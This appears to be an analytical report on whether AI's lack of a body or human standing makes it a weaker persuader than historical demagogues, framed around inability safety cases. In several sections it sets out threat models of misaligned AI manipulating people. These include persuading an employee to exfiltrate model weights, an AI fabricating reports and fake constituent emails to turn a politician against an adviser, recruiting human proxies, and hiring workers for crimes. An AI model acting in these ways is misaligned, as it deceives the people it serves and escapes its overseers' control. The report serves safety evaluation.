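# Physical presence, embodiment and known machine identity: do they make AI a weaker persuader than the humans of history?

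## How the argument from human persuaders to AI works, and what could break it

Persuasion means changing what other people believe or do by communicating with them. Preachers, demagogues and swindlers have used it to cause far more death and ruin than they could have with their own hands, and in some safety arguments they serve as a guide to what an AI system could do by talking. But an AI has no body, stands in no crowd, cannot hit anyone, and often talks to people who know it is a machine. Whether those differences matter bears on whether a company may call a new model safe to use or release.

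### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to do serious harm in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) traces the practice to aerospace, nuclear power and the car industry, and reports that leading AI developers now include it in their safety policies. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments for AI systems into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference).

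This report is concerned with inability, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) summarizes as the claim that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Clymer and colleagues require the claim to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

To build the argument, a developer first has a red team, people who play the attacker, list ways the system or its users might cause a disaster. The team then designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins such that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plan. For instance, opening an account on a gig-work website can stand in for earning money and spreading across the internet. Next, the developer trains the model on human demonstrations of the tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and the model must still fail. The developer must also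 argue that the ability will not appear during use and that the red team has not missed a strategy a real attacker would find. A wide gap between what the model can do and what the disaster requires, called a margin of safety, allows for some of the remaining doubt.

Clymer and colleagues rate such tests as practical and potentially strong, but they expect them to stop working as models improve, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) nonetheless applies this reasoning. It counts a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk because the model should lack the abilities that severe harm requires. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks a safety case inherited from Google DeepMind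 and lists open objections to its inability branch, including that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour, and that tools and memory might add skills the tested model did not have. It also describes the case for dropping the branch altogether as strong.

### Why persuasion is a separate difficulty

A model that cannot design a pathogen or break into a server might still persuade someone who can to do it. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) apply this to the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Even if a developer shows convincingly that a model could not hack its way out of the company, the model could still persuade an employee to copy the weights. The paper therefore argues that a safety case should address manipulation separately from cyberattack.

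Dassanayake and colleagues describe two ways to argue that a model could not take this route. In a direct argument, the developer shows that the model fails to manipulate human subjects in realistic tests. Passing might require, for example, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. In an indirect argument, the developer shows that the model lacks some ability that manipulation requires, such as long-range planning or a grasp of other people's mental states. The researchers consider the indirect argument weaker. It holds only if the list of required abilities covers every way manipulation could work, and strength in one ability may make up for weakness in another.

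The argument that an AI is harmless as a persuader because it has no body is an indirect inability argument that cites a missing body instead of a missing ability. It therefore has the same two weaknesses.

Developers already test for this kind of risk. Google's framework includes a level for harmful manipulation, labelled exploratory. A model reaches that level when it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses manipulation alongside cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

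### The argument from history

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some human beings have caused grave harm mainly through their influence over others.
2. An AI can influence people.
3. An AI's influence is enough like theirs, in kind and in strength, to lead to the same sort of result.
4. So an AI might cause similar harm by influence alone, and a developer cannot call it safe merely because it lacks weapons or hacking skill.

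The harmful persuaders of step 1 form a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate what a new case can do. This class is skewed because a prophet with thousands of followers is more likely to enter the historical record than one who never had a dozen. It is therefore a poor guide to how often influence ends in disaster, but a better guide to whether it can, and anyone making an inability argument has to deny that it can.

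Step 2 now has strong experimental support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders across 18,978 typed conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics, had been paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved their partners' views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a neutral chat, and the AI moved its partners' views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

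The humans in these contests also had to type, so they couldn't use their faces, voices or physical presence. The result therefore doesn't show how persuasive they would have been in person.

Step 3 is the one that the reply attacks. A disanalogy is a difference between the past cases and the new one that may make the estimate wrong. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, count the lack of a body among AI's possible handicaps as a persuader, although they also warn that highly persuasive AI could contribute to a loss of human control. Five features are at issue:

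- **Face-to-face charisma:** the effect of a speaker's voice, gaze and bearing on people in the same place.
- **Group ritual:** singing, marching, praying or confessing together, with the pressure to agree that comes with it.
- **Physical force:** the power to hurt, confine or guard people, held by the persuader or by loyal followers.
- **Human credibility:** the trust that a person earns by having a life, a reputation and something to lose.
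- **An audience that does not think it faces a machine:** every listener of every historical persuader took the speaker for a human being, and was right.

The argument from history supports only the conclusion that an AI *might* do similar harm, but a developer who answers it with an inability argument has to show that the AI *could not*. The developer must therefore identify a difference between the AI and the human persuaders and also show that this difference was necessary to the harm.

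### Attitude change, compliance and obedience

"Influence" covers at least three things. Attitude change is a shift in what someone says they believe or support, such as coming to favour a policy after a conversation. It is usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Compliance is doing what someone asks, whether or not one's beliefs have changed, such as signing a petition so that the canvasser will leave. Obedience is doing what an authority orders, often against one's own wishes, such as locking a prisoner in a cell on an officer's orders.

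Evidence that AI can change opinions need not carry over to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to British adults about real petitions, which people could then sign with their own name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Supplying facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but ranked last of eight for producing signatures.

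Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A persuader who converts hardly anyone may therefore still get existing supporters to act.

A Google DeepMind experiment with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India found a similar split between countries (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). On health and public policy, the Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit to an action or give up money, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

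These studies did not test obedience, since nobody in them was under orders. Signing a petition also requires little sacrifice. The worst historical cases involved people who killed or gave up everything they owned, and a 20-point effect on petition signing is weak evidence either way about such acts. How long the effect lasts matters too. Burtell and Woodside cite a 1953 observation by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues that a person may seem persuaded but show no lasting change in behaviour.

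### Three questions to ask of each feature

*Did the harm ever occur without it?* One clear case of the harm occurring without a feature is enough to show that the feature was not strictly necessary. A recent dispute over a different ability illustrates this. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was a comparison with human employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans.

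Six outside reviewers answered with counter-examples in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence of what a scheming machine would do. But they show that severe harm can get past ordinary oversight without stealth, which was the point in dispute.

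Counter-examples of this sort are limited evidence when several features are missing at once. A leader who reached his public only by radio worked without face-to-face charisma, but he may have had armed men and cheering crowds where his listeners were. Five cases that each lacked a different feature do not show that persuasion works without all five, as it would have to for an AI whose audience knows what it is. Cases that lacked several features at once are stronger evidence.

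An AI may find other ways to do what human persuaders did in person. It may recruit people who have bodies, and blackmail can rely on a secret rather than a threat of violence. An AI may also have advantages that no human persuader had. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed their AI's lead over human debaters to the quantity of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When they limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over specially coached debaters vanished. An estimate based on history can therefore be too low if it leaves out such advantages, as well as too high if it assumes human strengths that the AI lacks.

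Experiments can often show whether the absence of a feature such as physical presence weakens a persuader's effect or removes it, because they can compare the same request made in person and at a distance, or with and without a notice that the speaker is an AI. Most such comparisons find a difference in the size of the effect, which is seldom enough to support the argument that AI can't do what human persuaders did.

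### An example with invented numbers

Every rate in this example is made up, except for one borrowed threshold. Suppose a human persuader sitting across a table can talk 2% of employees into copying a confidential file, and an AI that types and is known to be an AI succeeds a tenth as often, with 0.2%. If conversations are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

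| Persuader | Success rate per conversation | Conversations | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, in person | 2% | 20 | 33% |
| AI, typing | 0.2% | 20 | 4% |
| AI, typing | 0.2% | 1,000 | 86% |
| AI at the 0.1% limit that Dassanayake and colleagues give as an example | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| AI, if the missing feature were strictly necessary | 0% | 1,000 | 0% |

The AI's lack of a body appears to offer real protection with twenty conversations each, but it offers none with a thousand, which is a small number for a system that a whole company uses. Only the last row supports an inability argument by itself. The developer could limit the AI to twenty conversations, but that limit would be a safeguard, so the argument would then rest on control rather than inability.

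The assumption of independence favors the AI, because employees talk to each other and one of them may raise the alarm. If one conversation in ten led to a report that ended the whole attempt, the AI's chance of ever succeeding would drop to about 2%. Here too, the AI's lack of a body provides only part of the protection, and the rest comes from employees who report the attempt and managers who act on the report.

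The odds also change when the harm requires more than one accomplice. If it requires ten, an AI that succeeds in 0.2% of its conversations has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of recruiting enough people in a thousand conversations, while a human who succeeds in 2% has a chance above 99%. A feature that hardly matters for finding one accomplice can therefore determine whether a movement forms. But if the AI holds ten thousand conversations, its chance also rises above 99%.

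## The case that bodily presence and human standing were essential

A movement needs many recruits who will do more than sign their names. Several writers have argued that a persuader needs a body, or a human being's place among other people, to win that many people and that much commitment. They disagree about what an AI is missing, and about whether the lack would make it less effective at building a movement or unable to build one at all.

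### Burtell and Woodside's list

Burtell and Woodside gave an early version of the case in 2023. People decide whom to trust partly from body language, speech patterns and other mannerisms, and a system behind a screen has to signal sincerity some other way. A body also gives a person firsthand experience, whereas a language model can write a restaurant review but has never tasted the food. People often distrust new technology, especially when they know that it fails or when they distrust the company or government that controls it. They also tend to adopt the views of those around them. Theorists of ritual consider this tendency strongest in crowds that sing or pray together, and it may not arise in a private chat with a machine.

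Burtell and Woodside themselves called the effect on trust unclear, because people might also assume that machines are *more* trustworthy than humans, and they left conformity as a question for research. They also listed advantages of AI, which can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, does not tire, and can play a role such as a therapist's and gain some of the trust that comes with it. They expected that an AI could persuade people who knew it was a machine.

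The point about speech is outdated, since AI systems now talk aloud and can appear as a generated face. The point about experience still holds, although a model can summarise the reports of thousands of people who did eat the meal. All the items on the list are reasons to expect AI to succeed less often, but they don't imply that it will always fail.

### The laptop, the trade and the fingerprint

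A fuller case appears in *Levels of superpersuasion*, a 2026 blog post by Bill Jackson. Jackson shares the economist Bryan Caplan's doubt that any intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself, and asks how much persuasion is possible short of that. Great intelligence does not always make up for a narrow channel, just as a superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces.

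Jackson's first example is that a mother can get her child to send flowers on Mother's Day but the chatbot Claude cannot, because the child knows that Claude is not their mother. If Claude starts to berate its user, the user can close the laptop, whereas the mother will still be sad at the next visit. Jackson also draws a comparison with cinema. Early audiences crouched when a filmed train came towards them, but audiences did not start running for the exits as films became far more realistic, because they knew they were in a cinema. If the comparison holds, better models will not remove AI's disadvantage as a persuader, because it comes from the listener knowing that the speaker is a machine.

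Film audiences don't flee from a train on screen because they know it is only a picture, but they still weep at films and react in many other ways. Closing the laptop protects people from an AI's persuasion only if they want to close it, and Jackson observes that many already seem to run their lives by Claude.

Some people answer doubts like Jackson's with the "AI box" experiments, in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI and tried to persuade volunteers by text to release him. Jackson replies that the volunteers knew they were dealing with Yudkowsky and not guarding a dangerous machine. Jackson adds that real prisons hold people of human intelligence who want to talk their way out and generally fail, but admits this is glib, since an AI might have to succeed only once. Prisons also use locks and supervise their guards, so their record is better evidence that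 these controls work than that prisoners are unable to persuade guards.

Jackson next argues that much human persuasion is a trade. An employer offers money and position, a stranger in a bar offers the chance of a romance, and even a mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a good car. An AI by default has no money, status or companionship to offer. Jackson grants that useful intelligence also has value, and that an AI that ran a business or a government very well would have plenty to trade. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post from the opposing side, adds that talk alone can supply other things people want, including romantic love, religious awe and a feeling of intellectual superiority. Some delusional users already seem to get these from chatbots, though the post acknowledges that such users are probably more mentally ill than average.

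Jackson's "fingerprint" argument is that a substitute has to match far fewer of an object's properties than a perfect counterfeit does. The substitute needs only the properties that let the object do its job, while the counterfeit also needs the many others that have little to do with the job. An electric car can do a petrol car's job, but anyone can tell them apart by listening or looking under the bonnet. So an AI could learn to do a persuader's work and people could still find out that it was a machine.

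This supports the case for human standing only if persuasion requires being taken for a human. If it doesn't, the argument supports the opposite conclusion, that a recognisable machine could do a demagogue's work, because matching the function is easier than matching the whole human.

Finally, Jackson thinks famous persuaders owed much to their situation. Carl Jung described Hitler as voicing what Germans already felt. Steve Jobs's gift for selling had little effect outside computers and phones. Rasputin depended on an isolated tsarina who believed he could heal her haemophiliac son, and stronger-willed people murdered him. Leaders also had posters on every corner, which an AI does not automatically get. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, treats the struggle for attention as a separate bottleneck.

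If a leader's influence came mostly from circumstances, less of it came from physical bearing, which weakens the case that bodily presence was essential. A system that talks with millions of people also doesn't need to make anyone as desperate as the tsarina was, because some of its users will already be in her position.

### How far Jackson thinks an AI could go

Jackson sorts persuaders into levels and judges each.

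| Level | What the persuader can do | Jackson's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade on some matters, less well than a good salesman | Already achieved |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match a motivated friend or the best local car dealer | Achievable if the handicaps are not severe |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match Jobs, Hitler or Rasputin, and give people new goals | Possible on the same condition, but at the limit of what humans have shown |
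| 4a. Many or personalised leaders | Do the same to a great many people, each in the way that suits them | Probably possible, and "could be quite scary" |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Make people act far out of character by baffling means | Would be surprising |
| 5. Total control | Make a person do anything the body can do | Would be very surprising |

Jackson's reasons for stopping at 4a have little to do with bodies. Jackson argues that hypnotists need willing and suggestible subjects and cannot make them do literally anything, and that total control might fail because brains are too chaotic to predict, need too much computation to simulate, or are too hard to read and steer through conversation. In a separate note, Jackson recalls that the psychologist B. F. Skinner expected a science of behaviour to make control like Hitler's repeatable, and that this never happened. Jackson attributes the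 failure to a whole culture having too many possible states for anyone to gather enough data, but admits that this is more assertion than proof.

Jackson's upper limit for AI persuasion is therefore higher than the historical record. A developer could not cite the post to show that an AI falls short of Hitler or Rasputin, because Jackson leaves level 3 open and guesses that 4a is possible. Jackson does say that cutting the AI off from large numbers of people would defeat it at 4a, but that is a safeguard rather than evidence that the AI is less persuasive.

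### Weber: charisma needs followers and proof

Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, treats charisma as a source of authority, meaning the likelihood that people will obey a leader's commands. He separates this from the influence someone gains by being attractive or good at discussion. By that standard, an AI that beats champion debaters has shown influence, but its wins don't establish whether anyone would obey it.

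In Weber's account, a charismatic leader is someone whom followers treat as having exceptional powers. Because this definition depends on the followers' belief, he includes Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, while allowing that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler. Followers give their recognition freely, in response to a sign or proof, which was originally always a miracle. The leader must then keep proving these powers. A leader who fails for long, and above all one who brings the followers no benefit, is likely to lose them. In China, a drought or flood could force an emperor to do public penance or even abdicate.

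In Weber's examples, leaders often prove themselves physically. Heroes win battles, shamans fall into trances, and rivals may settle their claims by fighting. Disciples live communally with the leader, supported by gifts. An AI can do none of this, nor can it fast or walk into danger to show that it believes what it preaches.

Yet Weber's definition of charisma requires belief and continuing success, without specifying that the success must be physical. An AI whose advice kept turning out well would have that kind of success. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) reads Weber as placing charisma more in the followers' recognition than in the leader's magnetism. Barisione, in *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, finds passages that place it in institutions, investiture rituals and roles as well as in individuals. Weber also describes another basis for obedience, legal authority, under which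 people obey impersonal rules and whoever holds office under them, and a company could give an AI such a role.

### Mercier: listeners check the speaker

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to influence, even for prestigious or charismatic speakers. Listeners compare a message with what they already believe and weigh the arguments for it. They also check whether the speaker is competent, means them well, and can be held to account for a mistake. Mercier calls these checks open vigilance. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, Mercier thinks mass persuasion by preachers, politicians and advertisers almost never produces big changes in public opinion. In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, he describes a study in which doubling a company's advertising budget raised sales by about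 1%.

Mercier also describes being fooled himself. A well-dressed stranger who said he was a doctor without his wallet asked him for 20 euros for a taxi, and Mercier gave him the money. Once he had accepted that the man was a doctor, it made sense to trust him with it. Mercier was persuaded in large part by the man's claim to a respected place in society, which a chatbot cannot make when people know it is a chatbot.

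Mercier's theory supports the case for human standing far more than the case for bodily presence, because physical presence is not among his checks. A machine can show competence, and months of good advice might earn it trust, but goodwill and accountability are harder for it to establish.

Kubsch (2026), a researcher in science education, doubts that Mercier's confidence applies to machines. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, he argues that listeners can learn something from a human speaker's assurance because the speaker stakes a reputation on it. Developers train AI models to produce what readers prefer, so the models write fluent and assured prose whether or not the content is right. In one check that Kubsch cites, a leading model drafted research proposals without grounding in the literature and fabricated 44.5% of the references. A false reference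 looks just like a real one. His argument is theoretical, and people can still compare a machine's claim with what they already know. That should protect them better against a request to kill a relative than against bad technical advice.

The Traditions of Conflict *Book Review* of Mercier's book accepts that writers have exaggerated human gullibility but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare. Mercier is also mainly concerned with changing minds, while the harm in question can come from getting existing supporters to act. The AI did this in the petition experiments, and it does not require overcoming anyone's vigilance.

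### From weaker to unable

An AI with several handicaps may still persuade some people. If the human persuader succeeds 2% of the time, as in the earlier invented example, and an AI lacks five features that would each have doubled its chances, the AI succeeds 1/32 as often, or 0.0625% of the time. In a thousand independent conversations, it would still have a 46% chance of at least one success.

A developer who puts AI's persuasive power at zero has to claim that no listener would ever go along without the missing feature. To support that claim, Weber would have to hold that followers accept only bodily proof, Jackson that people take extreme steps only in return for money, rank or human company, and Mercier that nobody acts on the word of a speaker who cannot be held to account. None of them goes that far. Mercier told Freethink that he was not claiming people are impossible to influence.

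### What experiments should find

If these writers are right about the handicaps, several results should follow.

- The same request should win more agreement face to face than by telephone or text, and adding a voice or a face should recover part of the loss.
- Telling people that they are talking to an AI should reduce its effect. If the cinema comparison holds, the reduction should persist as models improve.
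- An AI should do worse when people can leave at no cost, and better when it has known them for a long time or controls something they want.
- Several AI speakers who agree with one another should sway a person less than several humans would.

If this view is right, humans' persuasive advantage over machines should also grow as the request becomes more demanding. It should be smallest for changing opinions and largest for getting people to sacrifice or obey, so the AI's victory over champion debaters is only weak evidence against the view. The donations to Save the Children are stronger evidence against it, because people gave up real money.

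If bodily presence or human standing is strictly necessary, people should comply with an AI that lacks it no more often than a control group that received no appeal, however long the AI talks and however many people it tries. Small experiments cannot establish this, because after 300 attempts without a success the true success rate could still be about 1%. Meeting the example standard from Dassanayake and colleagues would take about 4,600 independent attempts without a success.

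## The case that words suffice and a known machine can gain from being one

Writers on the other side claim that words can persuade well enough without a body or a human reputation, that people will believe an AI they depend on even if it has no charisma, and that an AI can gain something from being a known machine. Each claim could be true even if the other two are false. Few of these writers deny that a body and a human reputation help a persuader.

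### Words without a body

Letters, books and broadcasts have influenced people who never met the writer or speaker, so some kinds of influence don't require physical presence. The claim that presence is replaceable is stronger, because it requires everything a speaker's presence supplies, such as attention, trust or pressure, to have a substitute that works through a screen.

Evidence seems to substitute for physical presence in changing opinions. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports conversations in which an AI tried to weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced its effect by about 7 points compared with the standard version. Cutting the AI's side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 made no clear difference, and neither did a notice that the AI would try to persuade them.

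The debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support the same conclusion. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group the persuaders came from. The researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's.

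Both results concern opinions, and in the petition experiments what changed people's opinions did not reliably get them to act. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* objects that persuasion often involves more than words. Charles Manson seems to have gained control of his followers through drugs and power games, and arguments alone would not reproduce that. Another commenter replies that AI can already generate images, video and sound, although these would not replace the drugs.

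Books and letters also had human authors, who often had a reputation or held office. They show that an author can persuade readers without being physically present, but not that a text can persuade them without a human author.

### An adviser people rely on

Cody Rushing (2026) argues in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* that listeners will have good reason to trust a powerful AI that is nearly always right, and may never notice the one claim that is false. Rushing thinks the usual picture of persuasion, a salesman working on a reluctant customer, is wrong for such a system.

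Rushing imagines a busy politician whose AI reports that a longtime adviser is secretly working against the politician. The politician once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the chief of staff remarks that the adviser has often been away. The AI fabricates a think tank report that criticizes the adviser's record. Constituents' emails, some of them synthetic, demand action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. Several sources seem to agree, but all of them lead back to the AI.

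Governments are already adopting AI quickly. In January 2026 the US defense secretary announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Rushing also argues that people tend to believe a source that has been useful to them, especially if colleagues and authorities believe it too, and a widely used AI would benefit from all of this. Corrections might not reach people, because the AI could omit them or summarise them unfairly.

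Jackson's point that a user can always close the laptop is weaker when doing so puts the user at a disadvantage. Rushing expects officials who distrust the AI to work more slowly than rivals who trust it, and cites the blogger Dynomight's similar view that opting out would be painful.

The argument assumes an AI that is trying to deceive, other AIs that may collude with it, and no safeguards. Even then, Rushing expects the AI to persuade most people only of "slightly crazy" things, like the adviser's disloyalty, and not that 1 + 1 = 3.

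A commenter on the post objects that human technical advisers are often biased too, for example by exaggerating threats from their own field, yet they have influence without being extremely persuasive and have not destroyed democracies. Rushing replies that a human adviser has had trouble influencing many decision makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves, while an AI would reach more of them and would also select and summarise what they read.

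The reader also expects developers to control what their models say on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. Rushing agrees that they will try, but isn't sure they will succeed well enough. When the reader asks which false belief would be catastrophic, Rushing has no particular one in mind. Many individually harmless decisions might add up to a catastrophe, or a few might matter a great deal, such as dismissing the right adviser.

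They end up partly agreeing. Rushing discusses systems that outperform humans at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. The reader accepts that officials would be tempted to defer to such systems on every strategic question, but would call this deference to competence, not persuasion. If that is right, the best historical comparison is with courtiers and chiefs of staff rather than prophets and demagogues. A developer who tested only how well a model argues could also miss the danger, since the model would not need to be unusually good at arguing.

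Jones, Wong and colleagues tested part of this mechanism in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser and could then change their answers. In one experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a record of good advice helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

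Feedback greatly changed how much participants relied on the AI. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded participants 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

Trust began high and fell only when people saw errors, so an AI may not need the long record of success that Rushing describes. But the questions were puzzles on subjects such as physics and probability. People in a trial run got about half of them right, and a wrong answer had little consequence. A politician knows a longtime adviser much better than a student knows the answer to a physics puzzle. The experiment supports Rushing most in matters where officials can't quickly tell whether the advice was good.

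Officials sometimes act on an AI's false claims without checking them. Another commenter cites a British case in which police banned Israeli fans from a football match, partly on the evidence of an earlier team visit that an AI had made up. The AI's claim was an error, not an attempt to deceive, but the police believed it.

### What a machine gains by being one

A human opponent may want to win and may think less of people who give in. A chatbot seems to have no ego or stake in the argument and does not appear to judge anyone, so arguing back can seem pointless. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, therefore expected people to feel less pressure from a machine, worry less about their reputation, and apply the machine heuristic, here the assumption that machines are neutral.

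In some experiments, people were more open to a message that contradicted their views when they believed an AI had written it. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes this work by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, in which everyone read the same text. The team's paper, *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views*, reports the result across four studies with 2,061 people, who considered the AI less biased and less intent on persuading them.

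Ballot and colleagues found the reverse when participants debated COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by 7 points if they knew the chatbot was an AI and by about 13 if they thought it was human. They also rated the supposed human as more neutral. For policy messages, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and human labels.

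An AI's apparent lack of a stake is also easy to attack. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about economic misconceptions. Some first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a picture of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes it, with one of that party's politicians. This warning led participants to write more and argue back more. It reduced persuasion by 28%, so almost three quarters of the effect remained.

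Lu and her colleagues tested messages that contradicted the reader's views, whereas a demagogue speaks largely to people already inclined to agree. There is some sign of a wider advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, participants checking political facts slightly preferred AI sources even to partisans of their own side. But an AI that asked people to free it or fight for it would reveal a stake of its own, so seeming neutral would help it much more as an adviser than as the open leader of a movement.

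### Borrowed bodies

An AI can also work through people who have bodies and social standing. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes a "portfolio of human proxies". The AI would support many ambitious people and then concentrate on those who make progress, so that less depends on any one person's luck. The heads of AI companies would be obvious early targets, since their chatbots reach almost a billion people. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* suggests that an AI could offer fanatics, the middle class and the upper class different reasons to support the same movement.

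The followers of such a proxy would see a human leader who can march with them, make sacrifices and take the blame. They might not know that a machine was involved. A successful proxy would therefore supply most of what the AI lacks.

The AI could also simply pay people. *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated* describes an "AI Criminal Mastermind" that plans a crime and hires people for it through labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. The workers need not agree with the AI about anything, and might not know what their task is for.

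An AI without a body must still win over at least one person to get a proxy, although that is far easier than winning over thousands. The proxy will also have their own aims, and may accept the AI's help and then stop obeying it, while the followers stay loyal to the human they know. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* has the impression that the people most attached to chatbots are older, and that the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful to an AI seem to resist. Hiring people costs money, and few will sacrifice as much for a fee as followers do for a cause.

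Even so, a developer who relies on the model's lack of a body has to show that the model could not persuade or hire anyone to act for it, which is much harder than showing that it has no body.

### A few receptive people

Most persuasion experiments report an average change, but some kinds of harm need only a few committed people. If a share *s* of an audience moves by *d* points and everyone else moves by *r*, the average change is *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *r*. Very different audiences can have the same average, as in these invented examples.

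| Audience of one million | Average change | People who move at least 40 points towards the persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 1 point | 1 point | 0 |
| 2% move 50 points and the rest stay put | 1 point | 20,000 |
| 5% move 40 points towards, 5% move 20 points away, and the rest stay put | 1 point | 50,000 |

Real results can be just as uneven. When Ballot and colleagues' participants knew they were debating an AI, their average fall was 7 points. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary, was 16.65, compared with 5.77 in the control group. If the AI had moved everyone by the same 7 points, the standard deviation should have stayed close to the control group's.

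The figures would fit about one person in six moving 42 points and the others moving only as randomly as the control group did, though other uneven patterns would fit too. In the AI group, 12% of people crossed the midpoint of the scale from belief to doubt, compared with fewer than 1% in the control group.

An experiment can easily miss a small minority of receptive people. If one person in a thousand would move 50 points and nobody else would move, the average would change by 0.05 points. A study of 400 people would have a 67% chance of including no receptive people, but a service with a million users would have about a thousand.

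The arithmetic shows how much an average could hide, but it is not evidence that a dangerous minority exists. Giving up a conspiracy theory is very different from agreeing to hurt someone, and the people who are easiest to persuade may have no access to anything dangerous.

Differences in susceptibility can even protect a target. Suppose the AI in the earlier example succeeds in 0.2% of its conversations because 0.2% of people always agree and the rest never do. If it talks to a thousand different people, it has an 86% chance of finding an accomplice. If it spreads a thousand conversations across the same twenty employees, its chance is only 4%, because asking an unreceptive person again achieves nothing.

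### Where the two sides expect different results

If words suffice, some people in history should have made great sacrifices for someone they knew only through print or radio, with no local group or deputy to urge them on. If presence was essential, every apparent case should turn out to have involved one or the other.

Both sides expect a request to work less well at a distance. They disagree about whether more time or better information lets the distant speaker close the gap, and about whether the gap widens until people refuse outright as the request requires more sacrifice.

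If being known as a machine can make an AI more persuasive, then disclosing that it is one should do little to weaken its influence. Disclosure should even help when the message contradicts the listener's views or the subject is embarrassing, and do harm when the listener thinks the AI serves an opponent. Jackson's comparison with cinema implies that disclosure would make the AI less persuasive in all of these situations.

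The adviser argument predicts that people who use an AI often will check it less and will keep following it after it makes a mistake unless someone shows them the error. Evidence that officials use AI for routine work but turn to human colleagues for serious decisions would count heavily against this argument. If there is a receptive minority, a small share of users should account for most of the extreme cases, and some of those users should have acted in the physical world on an AI's behalf.

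## What charismatic leaders achieved in person, by radio and in print

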